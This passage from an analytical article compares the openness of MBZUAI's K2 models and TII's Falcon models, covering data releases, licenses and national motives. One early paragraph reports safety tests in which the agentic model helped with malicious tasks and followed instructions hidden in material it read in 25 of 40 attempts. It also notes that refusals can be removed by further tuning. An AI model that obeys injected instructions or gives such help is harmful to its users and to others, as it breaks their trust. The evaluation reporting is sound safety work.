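The argument is weaker for the smaller models. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software bugs, Horizon's 7-billion-parameter model scored 72.4%, and the best rival of similar size scored 50.8%. The 3.7-billion-parameter model scored 65.6%, against 41.2% for the next best in its class. MBZUAI advertises both for phones. Larger open models could already do such work, but these run on cheap hardware, where no provider can watch for misuse. The reasoning itself also has a problem, because if every developer points to the previous release,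 none has to justify the total increase in what people can download.

In the institute's safety tests, the largest model almost always refused plainly harmful requests in ordinary chat, but it did much worse as an agent with access to files, a browser and other tools. It gave no meaningful help on 58% of 254 malicious tasks, compared with 72% for GLM-5.2. When attackers hid instructions in material the agent was reading, 25 of 40 attempts led to harmful assistance. The institute concludes that its results don't support letting any model in the family run unattended with broad authority.

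These tests provide little evidence about the worst outcomes because they exclude help with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons and use fixed prompts, whereas a real attacker would adapt. Refusals are also a limited protection in an open model because users can remove them with further tuning. K2 Horizon's users may not need to do so, since the institute publishes checkpoints from before the final tuning.

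At Davos, Xing answered that society has other safeguards. The idea of a nuclear bomb is public, he said, but a builder still needs materials and laboratories, and AI has to get "out of the computer" to do physical harm. That point is reasonable about bombs, but it doesn't cover theft, fraud or sabotage carried out through computers. Among direct requests for harm in chat, the largest model was worst at refusing to help with cyberattacks. In the Deep View interview, Xing accepted that he could "never rule out" a malicious user, but argued that openness also produces more people who know how to contain the damage. Whether defenders gain more than attackers probably depends on the type of harm. Developers can patch a published software flaw, but they can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

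He also told The Deep View that regulators should focus on products and their users and leave science mostly alone. Fully open models are hard to classify as either science or products. K2 Horizon is a research release, but MBZUAI also describes the largest model as "enterprise-ready" and offers the family through commercial cloud services.

Nearly all of these risks come from the weights. A criminal who has the finished model gains little from terabytes of training text, because using it to train a comparable model would cost millions of dollars. By the same calculation as before, pre-training alone would cost roughly $5 million to $9 million for the largest Horizon model. Companies and governments that can afford this gain more, since the data and the programs used to produce it would help them build their next model. Xing wants that wider competition, but anyone worried about how fast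 AI capabilities spread would see it as a drawback.

Open data can also reduce risk. Liu and colleagues argue that researchers can use the exact training text to design better safeguards. For example, they could remove dangerous technical material from it, continue training from an earlier checkpoint and measure whether the model becomes less capable of harm. If they had only the weights, they couldn't tell which documents to remove.

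## How TII's Falcon releases differ

More than half of the training text for Amber, MBZUAI's first fully open model, came from the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), another state-funded laboratory in Abu Dhabi. TII is the applied research arm of the Advanced Technology Research Council, a government body, and is best known for its Falcon language models. It usually publishes Falcon's weights and an account of how it trained them. It has also published part of its main dataset, RefinedWeb, but it did not release training code or intermediate checkpoints with the main 2023 models.

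### A small part of RefinedWeb

TII built RefinedWeb to show that thoroughly cleaned web pages alone could do as well as the usual mixture of web text, books and papers. Penedo, Malartic and colleagues (2023), in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, started from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They dropped pages from 4.6 million blocklisted domains, extracted the main text and kept only English, which left 48% of the documents. Rules against spam, repetition and stray lines such as navigation buttons cut that to 23%. They then removed near-duplicate documents and passages repeated word for word, which left about 12%.

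The result was about five trillion tokens, of which TII published 600 billion, or 12%. Penedo and colleagues give many of their filtering rules in appendices, so another team could build a similar dataset, but it would not contain the same text.

TII then trained three main models, with 7, 40 and 180 billion parameters. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (Almazrouei, Alobeidli and colleagues, 2023) reports that all three used the same data mix, with 76% from the English part of RefinedWeb. The rest was web text in other European languages, books, online conversations, code and technical writing, and TII released none of it. Falcon-180B trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, so the published extract covers at most 17% of its training text. Failing to find a test question in the extract is therefore very weak evidence that the model never saw it. For Falcon-40B, which trained on one trillion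 tokens, the extract could cover up to 60%.

Two smaller models, Falcon-RW-1B and Falcon-RW-7B, are exceptions. TII trained them on 350 billion tokens drawn entirely from the extract, so a search of the public text covers all their training data. Of TII's 2023 models, they come closest to LLM360's standard.

Outsiders have to trust TII's description of the main models' data, and part of that description can't be right. Almazrouei and colleagues list 214 billion tokens of books and name Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly out-of-copyright books, as the source. Gutenberg has roughly 75,000 titles, so each would have to average nearly three million tokens, more than three times the length of *War and Peace*. In their report on K2-65B, Liu and colleagues count 2.6 billion tokens in PG-19, a collection of Gutenberg's older books. Either TII used other books too or the count is wrong. K2-65B's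 documentation also has errors, but anyone can check it against the model's public data.

Training Falcon-180B took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations, seven times as many as K2-65B. Repeating the run on K2-65B's 480 GPUs would take about two years, so outsiders cannot realistically recreate the missing checkpoints. TII wrote its own training program, Gigatron, which ran on up to 4,096 GPUs with fairly slow connections between them. Almazrouei and colleagues describe the program in detail but do not list it among the items they released. Other developers could well have reused it, as they did EleutherAI's code.

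### What the Falcon licenses forbid

TII's first Falcon license, from May 2023, was much stricter than the later ones. It required companies that wanted to use Falcon commercially to apply for permission and pay royalties, and it counted models trained on Falcon's output as derivative works (TII, 2023). By November, TII had moved the 7- and 40-billion-parameter models to Apache 2.0, which lets people use a model for any purpose, sell access to it and license their modified versions on other terms, provided they keep the required notices.

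Falcon-180B came out in September 2023 under a license of TII's own. It was free of charge, but cloud companies could not sell shared access to the model, or to tuned versions of it, without a separate agreement. Companies could still build it into their own products. TII dropped this hosting ban from the licenses for Falcon 2 and Falcon Mamba in 2024, but kept other conditions that Apache 2.0 doesn't have:

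- Users must follow TII's acceptable use policy and bind anyone who receives the model from them to the same restrictions.
- Public statements about a modified version must prominently credit "Falcon LLM technology from the Technology Innovation Institute".

For Falcon 3, released in December 2024, TII's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2024) bans illegal uses, exploiting or harming minors or other living beings, spreading verifiable falsehoods to harm people, and using the model to "defame, disparage or otherwise harass others". Most of these bans are unobjectionable, but "disparage" could cover a harsh restaurant review.

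The bigger problem for a business is that TII may change the policy and users must follow the latest version. A company that builds a product on Falcon therefore agrees to any rules TII adds later, even though the copyright license is "perpetual" and "irrevocable".

The licenses also parallel Xing's argument that open source is more than open weights. They adapt the Apache license, which distinguishes source code from the object code compiled from it. The 2024 versions classify training datasets as source and trained models as object code, and describe the models as initially available "in Object form only" (TII, 2024). Under these definitions, a Falcon release is like a compiled program without its source. TII presumably wrote them to limit what it was licensing, not to make a point about openness.

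### The releases up to 2026

TII calls some of its models "open source" and others, including Falcon-180B, "open access". The distinction is useful because a model with restrictions on its use does not meet the Open Source Initiative's definition. News reports often omit this distinction. The newspaper Aletihad described all Falcon models as open source in its report on the 2025 launch of Falcon-H1, although TII's model page, *Falcon H1 7B Base*, lists the license as the "Falcon-LLM License".

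The Arabic models have been harder to obtain. When TII launched Falcon Arabic in 2025, people could download Falcon-H1 but not the Arabic model, according to Middle East AI News' *Falcon 3 LLM series gets first Arabic model*.

In its latest release, in October 2026, TII launched a speech recognition model, a model that reads Arabic text from images, and Falcon-Emirati, a 7-billion-parameter model for the Emirati dialect. TII trained Falcon-Emirati on Emirati material, standard Arabic texts about the country's culture and synthetic text based on resources for the dialect, according to Al Bayan's *معهد الابتكار التكنولوجي يطلق "فالكون إماراتي" ونماذج ذكاء اصطناعي عربية* (2026). The article names TII's own service, Falcon Chat, as the way to use the model and doesn't mention a download. If the chat service is the only way to use it, outsiders have less access than they had with Falcon-7B in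 2023.

TII doesn't seem to have released any training data since RefinedWeb. Its Falcon website, which is recent enough to include Falcon-Emirati, lists RefinedWeb as the only dataset in the family.

### Falcon and K2 side by side

The table compares TII's three main models of 2023 with K2-65B, using LLM360's seven criteria and the license.

| Item | Falcon 7B, 40B and 180B | K2-65B |
| --- | --- | --- |
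| Training code | No | Yes |
| Configuration | Yes | Yes |
| Model checkpoints | Final weights only | 140 of 380 when the report came out |
| Optimizer states | No | Not listed |
| Data mix | Yes | Yes |
| Data order | No | Yes |
| Available data | 600 billion tokens of English web text | The full training sequence |
| License | Apache 2.0 for 7B and 40B, TII's own for 180B | Apache 2.0 for weights and code, a separate license for the dataset |

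In LLM360's 2023 comparison, Falcon got ticks only for configuration and data mix. The missing tick for available data is fair, since outsiders can't get most of its training text. But Meta's first LLaMA got the same two ticks, although TII published 600 billion tokens of Falcon's web text and Meta published none of LLaMA's training data.

An outside rating of Amber broadly supports LLM360's description of its own work. The European Open Source AI Index's *Amber* entry, updated in April 2026, says the training data is well documented and openly available, and that the release includes training code and 360 checkpoints. It criticizes the model's page for not explaining intended uses or limitations, and the dataset's description for leaving out who funded the dataset and the legal status of the text. MBZUAI can't easily settle the legal status, because TII collected much of that text from other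 people's websites.

### MBZUAI built on TII's data

RefinedWeb supplied 665 billion of Amber's 1,259 billion tokens, or 53%. TII says it published 600 billion tokens, and the figures probably differ because different tokenizers split the same text into different numbers of tokens. Liu and colleagues write in their Amber paper that they combined the source datasets without leaving anything out, so Amber seems to have used the entire public extract.

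K2-65B took 47% of its training data from RefinedWeb. That is between 610 and 660 billion tokens, depending on which of its developers' totals is right, so K2-65B probably used the whole extract too.

MBZUAI's early openness therefore depended partly on TII's decision to publish some of its data. The university could have used other public web collections, but RefinedWeb was a good choice. In TII's own tests, a one-billion-parameter model trained on RefinedWeb averaged 59.8 on a set of tasks, compared with 57.8 for one trained on The Pile, a public dataset of mixed sources.

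This history supports Xing's case for publishing data. MBZUAI trained its models from scratch, so it couldn't use TII's weights as a starting point, but TII's text became the largest source of training data for two fully open models. Publishing even a fraction of a dataset can help another laboratory considerably, though that laboratory also inherits choices it can't fully inspect. MBZUAI's users can read every RefinedWeb page in Amber's training data, but not the pages that TII filtered out or kept back.

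MBZUAI did not depend on TII's RefinedWeb extract for long. The extract was too small for the 12 trillion tokens MBZUAI wanted for K2-V2, and the team was already building its own collection, TxT360, while K2-65B was still training. The first version of TxT360 had 4.83 trillion tokens of web text, about as much as the full RefinedWeb, and LLM360 published the code that produced it. Unlike TII, the team recorded how many copies of each document it found, and it later used counts of this kind to weight K2-V2's web pages.

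### Jais complicates the contrast

MBZUAI doesn't always publish its training data. Jais, an Arabic and English model that the university built with Cerebras and G42's subsidiary Inception, came out in August 2023, four months before Amber. The developers released the weights under Apache 2.0 and described the training data in a paper that Xing co-wrote, but they did not publish the dataset.

That is about what TII did with Falcon-40B, except that TII also released part of its data. The contrast is therefore between LLM360 and Falcon rather than between the two institutions. A change of mind at the university after Jais doesn't fully explain the difference, because the first K2 Think came later and its base model had secret training data. G42 was involved in both Jais and K2 Think, and a commercial partner may have reasons to keep data private, but two cases are too few to establish that.

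In October 2026, the same month TII released Falcon-Emirati, MBZUAI and the company Inception42 launched Jais 3. *Talking your language* (Arafa, 2026) presents it as a tool for Arabic dialects. Whether MBZUAI publishes Jais 3's training text would be a useful test of its policy. The institute withheld its Arabic collection even from K2 Horizon, which is not an encouraging precedent. Good Arabic text is much scarcer than English text, so MBZUAI and TII both have more to lose by releasing theirs.

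### Why each institution publishes

The closest thing to public criticism between the two is in LLM360's launch paper, where Liu and colleagues name Falcon among the models whose developers disclosed the data mix but did not release data ready for training. They make the same complaint about LLaMA and are criticizing the whole industry's practice, not TII in particular. A month earlier, TII's Almazrouei and colleagues had also complained about secrecy, writing that poor documentation of leading models was holding back research.

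TII's stated reasons for openness are mostly about spreading the technology. Almazrouei and colleagues write that sharing models speeds up progress and brings in more people to make them safe and reliable. Faisal Al Bannai, the research council's secretary general, said at the launch of Falcon-H1 that TII wanted "AI that works for everyone—not just the few". These are good reasons to release weights, but they apply equally to the 4.4 trillion tokens of RefinedWeb that TII kept. Almazrouei and colleagues don't explain why TII withheld them.

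TII's officials also talk about national strength. In a statement published by Abu Dhabi's Department of Government Enablement, Shahab Issa Abu Shahab, the council's director general, said the launch of AI71, a company that builds on Falcon, had made the UAE "able to compete and collaborate with frontline technology nations". At the launch of Falcon-Emirati, Al Bannai said that having such capabilities at home gave the country real freedom to set its own priorities. Najwa Aaraj, TII's chief executive, spoke of building "sovereign" AI. A country can have all of that without publishing anything. Releasing weights adds users and prestige with little downside, while releasing the data would also help competitors.

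In describing the national interest, Xing gives more weight to researchers abroad. Interviewed for *What Eric Xing's Abu Dhabi project says about the next phase* (Goldman, 2025), he called the UAE a "strong island" of alignment with the United States, and MBZUAI an "ambassador center" for American research norms such as open source and intellectual freedom. Goldman describes the university's open research as a way for the UAE to build soft power. Full openness suits that goal better than releasing weights alone, since scientists are more likely to respect an institution whose work they can check. That goal would also explain why MBZUAI pays to store and document material that most users will never download.

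Xing has also used openness to defend MBZUAI when questioned about its links to China. Asked in MBZUAI's *Q&A with Eric Xing* (2024) about access to chips that the United States bans from export to China, he said that the university had bought its chips legally, controlled access to its facilities and kept its projects open-source. Publishing everything makes research harder to hide, but it can't keep the results from China, because anyone there can download K2's weights, data and code.
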